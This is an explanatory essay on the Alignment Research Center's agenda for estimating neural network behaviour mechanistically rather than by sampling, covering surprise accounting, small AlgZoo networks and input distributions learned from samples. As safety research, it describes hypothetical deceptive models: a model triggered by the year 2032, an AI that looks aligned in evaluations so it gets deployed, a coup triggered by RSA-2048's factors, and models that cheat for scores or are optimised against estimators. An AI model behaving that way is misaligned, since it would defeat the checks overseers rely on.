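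If π contains the weights of h, G can run h once on the given position and return the output. This explanation is at most as long as the original network, it handles positions that nobody has played, and G draws no random samples. ARC's repair does not exclude it. The requirement that G work for every ε does exclude it in principle, because h has some error that does not shrink when G gets more time. The requirement that G work for every T also does, because a training algorithm could produce cryptographic functions that nobody can learn from examples. But if the tolerance is larger than the error of h, only the word "mechanistic" excludes this explanation.

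An estimate from h breaks the rule as Winer, of the Alignment Research Center, states it, because the only reason to believe h on an unplayed position is that it did well on played ones. This is dangerous with a model like the one Hilton describes, which behaves normally until it infers that the year is 2032. If E trains h only on contexts from before 2032, no example shows the change in behavior.

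h might also meet the accuracy standard despite this failure. Suppose one context in a million contains the trigger, and the true average there is 1 but h predicts 0. Suppose also that h is exact on all other contexts, where the output variance is 1/4. The mean squared error is then one millionth, so h meets the standard at every budget up to 250,000 runs per context.

Christiano expects an explanation of a chess program's play to include the mechanism by which trying to win leads to winning. If the program stops trying in certain situations, the estimated chance of victory would then fall in those situations.

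To exclude h, the mechanistic requirement has to cover what π contains as well as what G does with it. ARC does not put it this way, but the rule's phrase "for any object" suggests the same requirement. E may use runs to find that two parts of a network share an input and pass on that fact, which anyone can check from the wiring. But if E passes on a prediction about untried inputs that is supported only by the tried ones, the estimate extrapolates, regardless of which algorithm drew the samples.

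### Explanations that G cannot check

This division would be easy to enforce if G verified every claim in π, because a verified claim is equally good whether it came from samples, guesswork or another AI. Neyman does not require verification, for two reasons.

If a solution to train and explain is a theorem, it guarantees accuracy on average over the randomness of training, whether or not G can check π. If ARC had only experiments in which G did well on many trained networks, relying on E for the next network would itself be generalising from tried cases. Even a theorem would allow large errors on rare training runs, because it would guarantee accuracy only on average over seeds.

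The other reason is the case of the unlucky weights. E can follow T's search and determine that the weights it selects are unlucky, but E has no short proof of this, so Neyman has G accept the claim without proof.

The way E arrives at the assertion can affect the accuracy of its estimate, a point Neyman does not discuss. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a million settings with 1,024 fair outputs each, T measures each average on 1,024 random inputs instead of computing it exactly. The winner's measured average will be about 0.61, but its true average will be only about 0.55, because half of the measured excess over 0.5 comes from luck in the measurement. If E copies the measured figure into π, its estimate will be much too high. E can calculate the correction from the number of settings tried and the size of the measurement noise. The measurements in a training run are not a fair sample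 for the network that the run selects, but E can allow for this because it has the record of the selection.

Neyman admits that the unlucky-weights case conflicts slightly with an earlier claim in the same work, that π describes only a network's structure and G uses its computing time to determine the unstructured, random part. The refined position is that π should leave out randomness that arose by accident but include unusual randomness caused by training.

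Neyman extends this to the original principle, in which there is no training algorithm and π "comes out of nowhere". If an all-knowing adversary chose the weights because they were unlucky, π may include that fact too. Stating a fact about the weights is then close to stating the answer, and only the random contexts and the limit on π's length distinguish the two.

A rough calculation shows why multiplying G's time by the number of parameters, Neyman's less favoured alternative, would be enough if G had to verify π. Suppose the average output depends on K independent fair coin flips, and an adversary picks the worst of the 2^p networks that p binary parameters allow. That network's average lies about √(1.4p) standard deviations from 0.5. The default guess of 0.5 has a squared error of about 1.4p/(4K), against 1/(4m) for a sampling estimate with m runs. If m is less than K/(1.4p), the default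 is at least as accurate as sampling. If m is greater, 1.4p times as many runs are enough to check all K cases, so G needs no claim about luck.

### Why the explanation has to come from training

Winer argues that E may need the seed because the finished weights may not be enough, even though they determine everything the network does. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble a program without changing its behaviour, is possible. As Winer describes it, no efficient observer of the scrambled code could learn anything about the original algorithm beyond its inputs and outputs. Strictly, the guarantee is that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same size and behaviour. If a network's weights could be scrambled this way, mechanistic analysis of the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case.

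Winer argues about what a method must handle to withstand an adversary, and does not claim that ordinary training scrambles weights. ARC's response is to record each new structure as training adds it. The formal statement fits this plan because it gives E the seed. If T writes a readable program with a hidden trigger and then scrambles it, E can read the program before the scrambling. E might even be able to offer a proof by giving G the original program and the random bits that scrambled it, so that G could repeat the scrambling and compare.

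In a sense, the seed and the training code already explain the network completely. Winer points out that a short program and a random seed determine everything about AlphaZero, which had no training data beyond its own games. G could not use that description because replaying the training would take far too long. Winer tentatively suggests supplementing it with longer programs that reproduce the network faster. Winer calls many of these thoughts half-baked and says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into advice.

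The need to follow training from the start is also a practical weakness. Matolcsi raises the possibility that a company no longer trains models from scratch and only trains an old base model further. ARC would then have missed the stage when most of the structure formed. As Matolcsi understood ARC's position, this could make the plan unworkable unless the company agreed to train a new model.

If the plan works, whenever the model learns a fact, the explanation π will include it too. Winer's examples of such facts are that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer, and that a certain arrangement of stones in Go calls for a certain kind of move. An estimate made without the fact about ozone could miss a catastrophe that the model had learned how to cause. By the end of training, π would contain roughly everything the model had learned, in about as many parameters as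 the model has.

Some people ask whether this amounts to training a second model that ARC knows to be honest, and Winer concedes that the description is "very loosely correct". Developers would still need to train an ordinary network, chosen for performance, and for economic reasons they would probably use the mechanistic model to align that network and then deploy the network itself. π does resemble an imitator such as h in that gradient descent would produce both. An imitator gets low error by matching the network's outputs on the runs in its training set. ARC wants π to explain how the weights produce those outputs, but has not yet published a training objective that would reward this in a realistic network.

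## Choosing or correcting an explanation by comparing it with measurements

An obvious way to test an explanation is to compare the resulting estimate with a measurement. Suppose an estimator uses an explanation to estimate a network's accuracy at 90%, but the network gets 95% of 10,000 random inputs right. A researcher might then do any of three things.

- Reporting: the estimate stays at 90%, and the researcher records that it was about five points off.
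- Searching: the researcher looks for structure that the explanation left out, and changes the estimate only if a newly found fact about the network implies a different number.
- Matching: the researcher alters or replaces the explanation until the estimate comes out at 95%.

Reporting cannot break ARC's rule, because the measurement never enters the estimate. Searching uses the measurement only as a hint. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes cases in mathematics and physics where a result contradicts what someone expected. For example, simulated billiard balls favour one side of a table instead of spreading evenly, or a search algorithm succeeds 99% of the time instead of the expected 1%. Christiano argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the cause well enough for their analysis to agree approximately with the experiment.

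Revising an analysis until it agrees with an experiment differs from matching only if the final explanation supports its number without the measurement. In the three-bit circuit, a measured average near 1/8 would be a reason to doubt the default estimate of 1/16. Once someone notices that both halves of the circuit share an input, 1/8 follows from the wiring alone.

Someone searching for an explanation also has to know which gaps between estimates and measurements are worth explaining. Winer gives the example of a trained network whose average output is many standard deviations from an estimate that works on random networks. Comparing the gap with the estimator's usual error on random networks shows how unusual it is.

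### Choosing among a thousand candidates

Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 explanations of a network, with estimates of 0.000, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.999. Each might be a reasonable deduction from different assumptions about which parts of the network are unrelated. The network outputs 0 or 1, and its average over 10,000 random inputs is 0.4927. The researcher keeps only the explanation with the nearest estimate, 0.493.

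The result is the sample average rounded to three decimals. Rounding changes it by at most 0.0005 here, while the sampling noise is about 0.005, so the estimate is practically as accurate as ordinary sampling. Like ordinary sampling, it also tends to miss rare events. If a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, the researcher would almost certainly choose the explanation that puts its rate at 0.000.

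Choosing one of 1,000 options by comparing them with measurements can convey up to log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information, all of it from observed behaviour. The choice conveys less if the researcher could already have guessed roughly where the average would fall. Random contexts make this kind of selection harder, as they do for stored answers, but they don't help when there is only one average to estimate.

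An explanation can be matched to measurements even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a researcher knows ten correct facts about a network, each of which moves the estimate by a different amount. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of facts to include, so choosing the set that best fits the measurement again uses up to 10 bits of measured behaviour. One protection is to fix the rule for including facts before looking at the measurement, such as using all of them or adding them from largest effect to smallest until the computing limit is reached.

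Formal proofs do not have this problem. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) discusses work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer trained to find the largest of several numbers. A researcher with 1,000 valid proofs can safely pick the one with the highest bound, because every bound is true.

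In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) estimates the accuracy of the same model by approximating the error terms that a proof has to bound. The estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are. But an approximation can be wrong in either direction, so choosing approximations by how close they come to the measured accuracy would be matching. Wu found it confusing to separate the estimator from the explanation in this setting and treats them as one object. When that object is built for a single network, readers cannot tell from an accurate estimate whether its author would have chosen the same approximations without knowing the answer.

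### An error rate calculated from ten weights

For the smallest network discussed in AlgZoo, the Alignment Research Center calculated an error rate without matching. The network has two hidden units and ten weights. It reads two independent standard Gaussian inputs, x₀ and then x₁, and has to give the position of the second-largest, which with two numbers is the smaller one.

ARC also built a perfect version by hand, which makes the mechanism easier to see. After reading both numbers, one hidden unit holds ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and the other holds ReLU(x₀ − x₁). Only one of these is above zero, and which one determines the answer. The trained network is a slightly distorted version of this.

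Let Δ be the trained network's score for position 1 minus its score for position 0. For the answer to be right, Δ must be negative when x₁ is larger and positive when x₀ is larger.

1. The hidden units are ReLUs with no constant terms, so the plane of possible inputs (x₀, x₁) divides into wedges that meet at the origin, and Δ is linear on each wedge. From the signs and sizes of the weights, ARC deduces that there are six wedges, and that on each of them Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive a₀ and a₁.
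2. Four wedges lie entirely on one side of the diagonal x₀ = x₁. Comparing a₀ with a₁ on each shows that Δ always has the right sign there.
3. The other two wedges straddle the diagonal. On these, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2^11, or 2,048. The network errs only in the thin sliver between the diagonal and the line a₀x₀ = a₁x₁.
4. Near 45 degrees, two lines whose slopes differ by 1/2,048 are separated by an angle of about 1/4,096 radians. The two slivers together therefore take up about 1/2,048 of the 2π radians in a full turn.

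Standard Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000. According to ARC, this is very close to the measured rate.

The calculation doesn't use the measured rate, so the comparison counts as reporting. The calculation also leaves little room for adjustment, because anyone can compute a₀ and a₁ from the weights to any precision. Sampling is much less efficient here, since a test of 13,000 random inputs would find no errors about 37% of the time.

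### Surprise accounting

ARC also asks how much of a network's performance an explanation accounts for. Surprise accounting measures this in bits, where an event of probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, so that one bit is as surprising as one correctly called coin flip:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the result, given the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight input bits. After trying a few inputs, someone notices that the output always seems to be TRUE. By default, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given TRUE or FALSE, so a circuit that always outputs TRUE has 256 bits of surprise. Facts about the wiring, added one after another, reduce this number.

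| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Also, each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last row amounts to a proof, because the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, and "A or not A" is always true. The circuit's designer made the bottom half by copying and negating a random top half, so ARC expects that no explanation is more economical.

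For the ten-weight network, ARC counts about 40 bits. Checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1 in size, takes 14 bits. Comparing a₀ with a₁ on the four easy wedges takes 4, and the two near-equalities take about 11 each. The four comparisons follow from the size checks, so 36 bits may be a fairer total. Almost no surprise remains, because the calculation is nearly exact.

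ARC says it fully understands a network when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. ARC considers this plausible here, since training probably had to push a₀ and a₁ close together.

ARC describes the surprise of an explanation both as the number of free parameters it has and as the number of times it happened to work out for no apparent reason. These two descriptions can lead to very different amounts of surprise for a constant copied from measurements.

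- If a free parameter costs only the bits needed to write it down, copying is cheap. "The error rate is 1 in 13,000" takes about 14 bits, against 40 for the derivation. For the circuit, "the average is 1" picks out one of 257 possible averages, which takes 8 bits, against 23 for the real explanation. Copying would beat understanding in both cases.
- If the charge is for working out without a reason, copying gains nothing. By default, the chance that all 256 outputs are TRUE is 1 in 2^256, and the copied average offers no reason for it, so it should cost the full 256 bits. The surprise moves from one term of the sum to the other, and the total stays the same.

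ARC does not work through this case. It compares the total to the Bayesian information criterion, a statistical score that adds a modest penalty for each fitted parameter, but that would not stop anyone from copying the answer. To penalise copying, the total has to count how improbable the copied value was before anyone explained it.

In 2024, ARC proposed finding explanations automatically by using gradient descent to minimise total surprise, which counts both the explanation itself and whatever it leaves unexplained. The unexplained part depends on what the network does, which for a large network someone would have to measure on samples. The search would therefore favour explanations that fit the measurements. The size of the surprise counted for the explanation itself matters because only that term would keep the search from choosing an explanation that merely matches them.

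### An accuracy of 95.3% that nobody has derived

ARC's method for the ten-weight network checks the wedges one by one, and the number of such regions grows exponentially with network depth. For a 32-weight network that finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. It produced two estimates that require different amounts of computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC believes it more or less understands this network.

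The next network ARC studied closely has 16 hidden units and 432 weights. It reads ten numbers and finds the position of the second-largest 95.3% of the time. With no analysis, a mechanistic estimate would be 10%, because there are ten possible positions. The 95.3% is a measurement, which ARC could not derive when it published AlgZoo in January 2026.

ARC had worked out part of the mechanism from the weights. Two hidden units are nearly isolated from the rest. One holds approximately the largest of the numbers before the latest one (or zero if they are all negative), and the other holds how much the latest number raises that maximum. Three more units build on these two, and some of them hold the maximum of the sequence with one recent number left out. But most of the other 11 units have denser connections, and ARC had not worked out how the errors in its approximations add up.

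ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy. This proves that the mechanism can do the task, but it is not an estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Attributing the trained network's 3.7-point shortfall from 99% to approximation error would be matching, because the 3.7 figure comes only from the measurement.

Several people have since posted partial analyses of the 432-weight network online. One fitted formulas to the recorded values of four hidden units, using the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest arrived. The formulas fit well, but the fit is still only an observation about the recorded runs. Another found that the network makes no mistakes when every input except the two largest is set to zero. This suggests that smaller numbers interfere with the answer, which is a good clue for a search, but it does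 not predict how often they interfere.

The second analyst also tried an approach closer to derivation. If we know which ReLUs are active at each step, the remaining steps combine into a single linear map that we can calculate from the weights. To estimate accuracy this way, the analyst would still have to deduce from the weights how often each pattern of active ReLUs occurs. None of these posts derived the 95.3%.

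### Why one close estimate proves little

Even if someone derives a figure near 95.3%, it could be close by luck. A random guess between 0% and 100% has about a 1% chance of landing within half a percentage point of the truth. If a hundred people try methods no better than this, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets that close, and that person's method is the one others will hear about.

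ARC therefore asks for a method whose error is small on average over many networks. One way to test this with little compute is to add enough random noise to the original network's weights to change its accuracy significantly, then compare the method's estimate for each noisy copy with that copy's true accuracy. ARC tested its estimates for the 32-weight network this way. A better way, which takes more compute, is to train new networks from different random seeds, and AlgZoo includes five more with the same architecture as the 432-weight network.

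A copied constant fails this test badly. Suppose the noisy copies' accuracies average 90%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An estimator that always returns 0.953 matches the original's accuracy exactly, but its mean squared error over the copies is 0.05² + 0.053², or about 0.0053. A sampler needs only 17 runs per copy to do better.

However, the noise has to be large enough. If it changed the accuracy by only about a tenth of a point, the constant's squared error would be around one in a million, and a sampler would need about 45,000 runs per copy to match it.

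Networks trained from new seeds are a harder test than noisy copies of a single network. An assumption that happens to suit the original network may also suit its copies, while a network trained from another seed may solve the task differently. But if a researcher keeps adjusting the method until it does well on all five extra networks, the adjustments carry information about those five, as they do when someone tunes constants for a contest. A fair test then needs networks that had no influence on the method.

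### Whether a track record is also extrapolation

Relying on an estimator for a new network because it did well on a hundred separately trained ones is induction. An estimator is itself an object, with networks as inputs and numbers as outputs, and Winer states ARC's rule for any object. Read literally, the rule forbids assuming that the estimator's unseen behaviour resembles its seen behaviour.

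ARC does not apply the rule this way, since Neyman accepts either empirical tests or formal proofs for checking whether a method competes with sampling. This is consistent if the rule governs how an estimator calculates its number, not how people decide whether to believe it. Someone may trust a pocket calculator because it has never been wrong, but it still calculates 17 × 23 by arithmetic. Christiano's case for expecting explanations to exist is also inductive, since it rests on how often people have found them.

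But this kind of trust has the same weakness as a sampled average, because it extends only to networks like those in the record. For example, the Alignment Research Center's algorithm for random MLPs has an excellent record, but that gives little evidence of how well it would work on trained networks.

The problem becomes worse if developers train a model against the estimator, which ARC hopes they will eventually do. In the plan Winer describes, developers would estimate the probability that a model causes a catastrophe and then optimise the model to lower that estimate. Training could lower the estimate by making the model safer, or by finding weights for which the estimator's answer is too low.

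The second possibility resembles the case of the unlucky weights. If the estimator's errors are normally distributed and training in effect picks the lowest estimate from a million equally dangerous networks, that estimate will be too low by nearly five times the typical error. Tests on networks not selected this way would not reveal this error.

Developers could extend the record by testing the estimator on networks trained against it, but this assumes the next round of training will be no better at finding the estimator's mistakes. A guarantee for every setting of the weights would make that assumption unnecessary. The matching sampling principle requires such a guarantee when the estimator is given a suitable explanation, with the average taken only over contexts. ARC's proof for random MLPs instead covers the average over random weights.

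## Learning the input distribution from samples

An estimator needs the probability of each input to average a model's outputs. In the examples so far, the problem specified those probabilities, because the inputs were random bits, whole numbers up to 2^30 or Gaussian noise. Wu and colleagues start cumulant propagation from a Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations, and Hilton also assumes a given input distribution. No formula gives these probabilities for a deployed chatbot, whose inputs are whatever people type.

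Winer points out that no mechanistic analysis can reveal how often people ask for homework help and how often for relationship advice. The model's weights determine how it answers each question, but the proportions depend on what people ask, so finding them requires counting actual questions.

Suppose a chatbot receives only homework and relationship questions, and an analysis of its weights shows that it gives a dangerous answer to one homework question in a million and one relationship question in 10,000. If 5% of the questions are about relationships, the overall danger rate is about 6 in a million. If 20% are, it is about 21 in a million. In the second case, reading 10,000 questions would determine the share to within about 0.4 percentage points, and so the danger rate to within about 2% of its value. Running the chatbot on the same questions and counting dangerous answers would find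 none about 81% of the time.

The 10,000 questions are evidence about the people who wrote them. Nobody has to look at the answers.

### Infer, then compute

Winer generalises this into a procedure with three steps.

1. Assume a family of possible input distributions, such as all Gaussians, perhaps with a prior that makes some members of the family more likely than others.
2. Infer the distribution's parameters from the observed inputs.
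3. Compute the model's average output over the inferred distribution mechanistically, from the weights.

The observed inputs affect the estimate only through the parameters, and the procedure never averages the model's outputs on those inputs. It does generalise from seen inputs to unseen ones. Winer accepts this kind of generalisation about the source of the data because, data poisoning aside, nobody has optimised that source to fool us.

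*Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026) carries out the third step exactly for a small trained network. The network has one hidden layer of 12 ReLU units and estimates the health of lithium-ion battery cells from two electrical measurements. Temperature fluctuations make these measurements uncertain, and a two-dimensional Gaussian describes that uncertainty.

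A weighted sum of Gaussian inputs is also Gaussian, so the weights directly give the mean m and standard deviation s of the sum entering each hidden unit. The unit's average value is then

s · φ(m/s) + m · Φ(m/s),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below z. With m = s = 1, for example, the unit averages about 1.08. The network's average output is a weighted sum of these averages plus a constant. Thompson and McCrory checked their formulas against up to a million random runs per test case, and the disagreement shrank at the rate that sampling noise alone would produce.

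They expect other input distributions to need different mathematics. This somewhat complicates the first step, since the families of distributions that make the computation easy may not describe the inputs well.

### A Gaussian with an unknown mean

Winer's simplest case has a single input x, drawn from a Gaussian with known variance σ² and unknown mean. We observe T inputs and want the average of f(x).

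Averaging the outputs on all T inputs has the usual expected squared error of sampling, Var f / T. The alternative is to average the inputs themselves, which gives an estimate of the mean with variance σ²/T, and then to compute the average of f over a Gaussian centred there. If the estimated mean is off by a small amount δ, the computed average is off by about δ · E[f′], where E[f′] is the average slope of f. The expected squared error is therefore approximately

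σ² (E[f′])² / T.

Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/T, but Winer notes that the second has a better constant. A formula that Wu and colleagues use to carry covariances through a layer shows why. For a single Gaussian input it reduces to

Var f = σ² (E[f′])² + σ⁴ (E[f″])² / 2 + σ⁶ (E[f‴])² / 6 + …

No term can be negative. Sampling's error includes the whole sum, while the inferred-mean method's error includes only the first term, so to leading order the inferred-mean method's error is never larger. The two errors are equal only if every later term is zero, which means that f is a straight line. In that case the methods return the same number, because the average of a + bx over the observed inputs is a + b times their average.

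"To leading order" matters when there are very few inputs. For f(x) = x², where x has a true mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the inferred-mean method has an expected squared error of 3 from a single input, against 2 for sampling. We can fix this by averaging f over a Gaussian with variance σ²(1 − 1/T) instead of σ². By the Rao–Blackwell theorem, the expected squared error is then no larger than sampling's for any number of inputs T.

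The advantage can be large for rare events. Suppose x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and f is 1 when x exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The true average of f is about 0.00135, so sampling has a mean squared error of 0.00135 × 0.99865 / T, or about 0.00135/T. A step function has no ordinary slope at the step, but its average still changes smoothly as the mean of x shifts, at a rate equal to the Gaussian density at 3, about 0.00443. Squaring this rate gives an error of about 0.0000196/T, about 69 times smaller than sampling's.

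With 1,000 inputs, sampling typically misses by 0.0012, almost as much as the quantity itself. The inferred-mean method typically misses by 0.00014.

Winer says that nothing deep is happening here. The factor of 69 comes from assuming that the inputs are Gaussian, not from mechanistic analysis. Someone could infer the mean from the same 1,000 inputs, generate a million artificial inputs from the inferred Gaussian, run f on those and average the outputs. The typical error would still be about 0.00014. This method would break ARC's rule because its last step treats f as a black box, but it would use the data just as efficiently. Mechanistic analysis would reduce the computation needed in the last step and, ARC hopes, catch behaviour that artificial inputs fail to trigger.

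### When the inputs are not Gaussian

Suppose the inputs actually follow a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The probability that x exceeds 3 is then e^(−3√2)/2, or about 0.0072. The inferred-mean method still returns about 0.0013, less than a fifth of the true value.

More data does not fix the error from assuming the wrong family. As T grows, the estimated mean converges to the correct value of 0, but the computed answer converges to 0.0013, which is wrong. The Gaussian method's squared error levels off at about 0.000034, while the squared error of sampling keeps falling. Below about 210 inputs, the Gaussian method is still more accurate because sampling is so noisy. At 10,000 inputs, sampling is typically off by 0.0008 and the Gaussian method by 0.0058.

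Learning the variance from the data as well doesn't help, since the Laplace inputs do have variance 1. It reduces accuracy when the inputs are Gaussian, because the error then includes the second term of the formula for Var f as well as the first. The advantage over sampling falls from a factor of 69 to about 12.

| Assumed in advance | Learned from the inputs | Gaussian inputs needed for a typical error of 10% | Answer with unlimited Laplace inputs |
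|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian shape and variance | Mean | 1,100 | 0.0013 |
| Gaussian shape | Mean and variance | 5,900 | 0.0013 |
| No particular shape (ordinary sampling) | No parameters; outputs are averaged | 74,000 | 0.0072 (correct) |

The same trade-off appears in *Simulation Based Inference of a Simple Neural Network Structure* (2026), which approximates the distribution of a summary statistic with a fitted Gaussian. The errors grow when the true distribution is far from Gaussian, and a histogram is then a satisfactory alternative.

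Taking a histogram to the extreme turns the procedure back into ordinary sampling. If the inferred distribution gives each of the T observed inputs a probability of 1/T and every other input a probability of zero, the exact average of f over it is the average of f on the observed inputs. This distribution is absurd because it implies that nobody will ever type anything new, although someone could defend the average as a mechanistic computation over a learned distribution, since running f on an input is a deduction. Any reasonable family of distributions gives some probability to inputs outside the sample, and the estimator then has to work out from the weights what the model does with them.

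The observed inputs can also show that the chosen family of distributions is a bad fit. We would expect one or two of 1,000 Gaussian inputs to be above 3, compared with about seven of 1,000 Laplace inputs. A researcher can compare the observed count with these numbers without running the model. Switching to a heavier-tailed family because it fits the inputs better is still learning about the data, but switching because the resulting estimate agrees better with the model's measured outputs would be matching, as it is for explanations.

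### High-dimensional inputs

Real inputs have many dimensions, so a flexible family of distributions has a great many parameters. Wu and colleagues mention that Fischer and colleagues (2022) applied a method close to cumulant propagation to MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. Fischer and colleagues described the images of each digit by their cumulants and trained small networks on the resulting estimates. Their implementation focused on means and covariances, which amounts to treating activations as Gaussian.

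An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Describing the images of one digit takes 784 means and about 308,000 variances and covariances, and the third-order cumulants would add about 80 million numbers. MNIST has only about 6,000 training images per digit, too few to estimate all of these numbers separately with any accuracy. An estimator has to assume something about how the numbers relate to one another, which is why Winer thinks the problem probably makes sense only with a prior over the parameters.

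Winer suggests two kinds of prior. In the first, the inputs are Gaussian, with any mean and with covariances that follow a power law. In the second, which is far more flexible, the inputs come from passing Gaussian noise through a diffusion model with random parameters. A diffusion model is a type of network that turns noise into realistic images or other data. Inferring its parameters then resembles training a generator on the observed inputs. If g is the generator and z the noise, the quantity to estimate becomes E[f(g(z))], and the only remaining distribution is that of z, a known Gaussian.

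In a discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one participant objected that learning the input distribution with a generator g "just passes the buck", because g is also a trained network and the estimator must explain it as well as f. Another participant replied that if explaining a network adds only a small amount to the compute needed to train it, then explaining the generator should be feasible too. Both agreed that at some point a network has to learn from real data, and that its behaviour needs explaining.

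Even a perfect explanation of g would only show what the generator produces. The evidence that people will type similar things is still the sample the generator was trained on.

### Inputs too rare to appear in the sample

Checking an inferred distribution against the observed inputs works only in regions that contain enough of them. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian, except that one in a million comes from another source and has a value near 10. A sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none of these, so testing it would not reveal the other source. If the model fails whenever the input x exceeds 9, its true failure rate is about one in a million, but the inferred Gaussian gives a rate of about one in 10^19.

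So this use of samples introduces an error that analyzing the model cannot remove. Even if the third step identified exactly which inputs cause failures, the estimate would still weight them by probabilities from the assumed family of distributions.

Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) gives an example closer to language models. Suppose an analysis shows that an AI behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. Matolcsi considers it very plausible that they are correlated. Any such correlation is a fact about the prompts people write, and the model's weights may not contain it.

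The sample provides little information about how strong such a correlation is. If one in ten of the prompts with each property had all three, the probability of all three would be 2 in 100,000, or 2.5 million times the independent figure. A sample of 10,000 prompts would still include no example with all three about 82% of the time. The presumption of independence is a reasonable default here, but in this case studying the model cannot correct it.

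According to Matolcsi, ARC thinks nobody can hope for better. ARC's reasoning is that a good explanation should already include any correlation the model has learned, and the estimator does not need more information than the model has. Matolcsi finds this reasonable for a scheming model but doubts that it helps with ordinary misbehaviour, because a chatbot that behaves erratically on certain prompts may have no information about how often those prompts will occur.

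A developer could also avoid learning the real distribution. Matolcsi describes an approach where an attacker searches for distributions on which the estimated probability of catastrophe is high, and the developer trains the model to lower the estimate on each of them. The estimates then don't need to match real frequencies, but the attacker has the difficult task of describing a complicated distribution of realistic inputs without being able to name any particular input that causes a catastrophe.

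This method would miss some triggers too. In an old example of Christiano's, an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has yet factored, and then attempts a coup. Any distribution that people can write down today gives the correct factors an astronomically small probability. An accurate estimate of the catastrophe rate would therefore be astronomically small too, even though the factors may become common knowledge once computers are powerful enough.

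### Work so far

Winer wrote in June 2026 that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had spent very little time thinking concretely about real data, but that over the preceding months the subject had changed from a problem ARC did not know how to approach into a series of bounded technical questions it had not got around to. In mid-November 2026, Winer's article was still the newest on ARC's blog. Wu and colleagues list input distributions available only as samples among the key open challenges for their method.

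In the 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano proposes to represent facts about the environment with the same kinds of flexible models that machine learning uses, and to train those models to predict intermediate quantities instead of raw data. ARC would still have to decide which facts to model. Christiano suggests learning everything about the environment that is needed to predict the AI's training loss, which should cover at least everything the AI could have learned from the same data.

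This criterion is least informative about rare inputs. An input that occurs one time in a million usually has almost no effect on the average loss, so a model of the environment can predict the loss well even if it is badly wrong about how often that input occurs.

In August 2026, in *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still listed extending the work to models trained on real-world data among ARC's most ambitious goals. He gave the whole set of goals about a 10% chance of success before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's work obsolete. In the discussion that followed, he acknowledged that the learned hypotheses about the data "do need to generalize well", even if the analysis of the model is entirely mechanistic. ARC plans to start by explaining networks in purely computational settings such as chess, where the rules and the players define the distribution, so there is nothing to learn from samples.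 Christiano expects that once this works, ARC could test its approach to real data fairly quickly.

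## Separating facts about the data from facts about the model

An estimator that learns its input distribution from samples generalizes from seen cases to unseen ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) forbids this when the cases are a model's outputs, so allowing it for inputs needs a justification. Winer, of ARC, argues that gradient descent has repeatedly adjusted the model's weights to make the model look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us, while nothing has adjusted nature in that way. Winer concludes that black-box methods are safe for the process that generates the data, but that the model needs careful dissection. In a footnote, Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data.

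### What optimisation does to a sample

There is some reason to suspect the model. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes an AI whose only goal is to be deployed as widely as possible. It would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation, so training would reinforce its goal instead of correcting it. That case is hypothetical, but in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that a milder version already exists, because current training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

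A fresh random sample is still good evidence about an average after optimisation, but optimisation affects which inputs the model still fails on. Suppose a learned input distribution leaves out a kind of input that makes up one in a million real inputs. If the model fails on one in a million inputs of every kind, the omission hardly matters. If training has instead removed all the failures on common inputs, and the model now fails only on the missing kind and on every input of that kind, the true failure rate is still one in a million, but the estimate from the learned distribution is zero.

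The mistake about the data is the same in both cases, and the data source was not optimised in either. Winer does not draw this conclusion, but the argument needs more than an unoptimised source. It also needs errors about the data to be unrelated to the model's faults. Training tends to leave failures on inputs that samples miss, so the two can line up even when the source is unoptimised.

### Which facts may go unexplained

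Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its agenda. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* names empirical regularities as Matolcsi's biggest fear about finding explanations, and as the point on which the project is likely to fail. (ARC itself recommends Matolcsi's essays to readers who want to understand the objections.)

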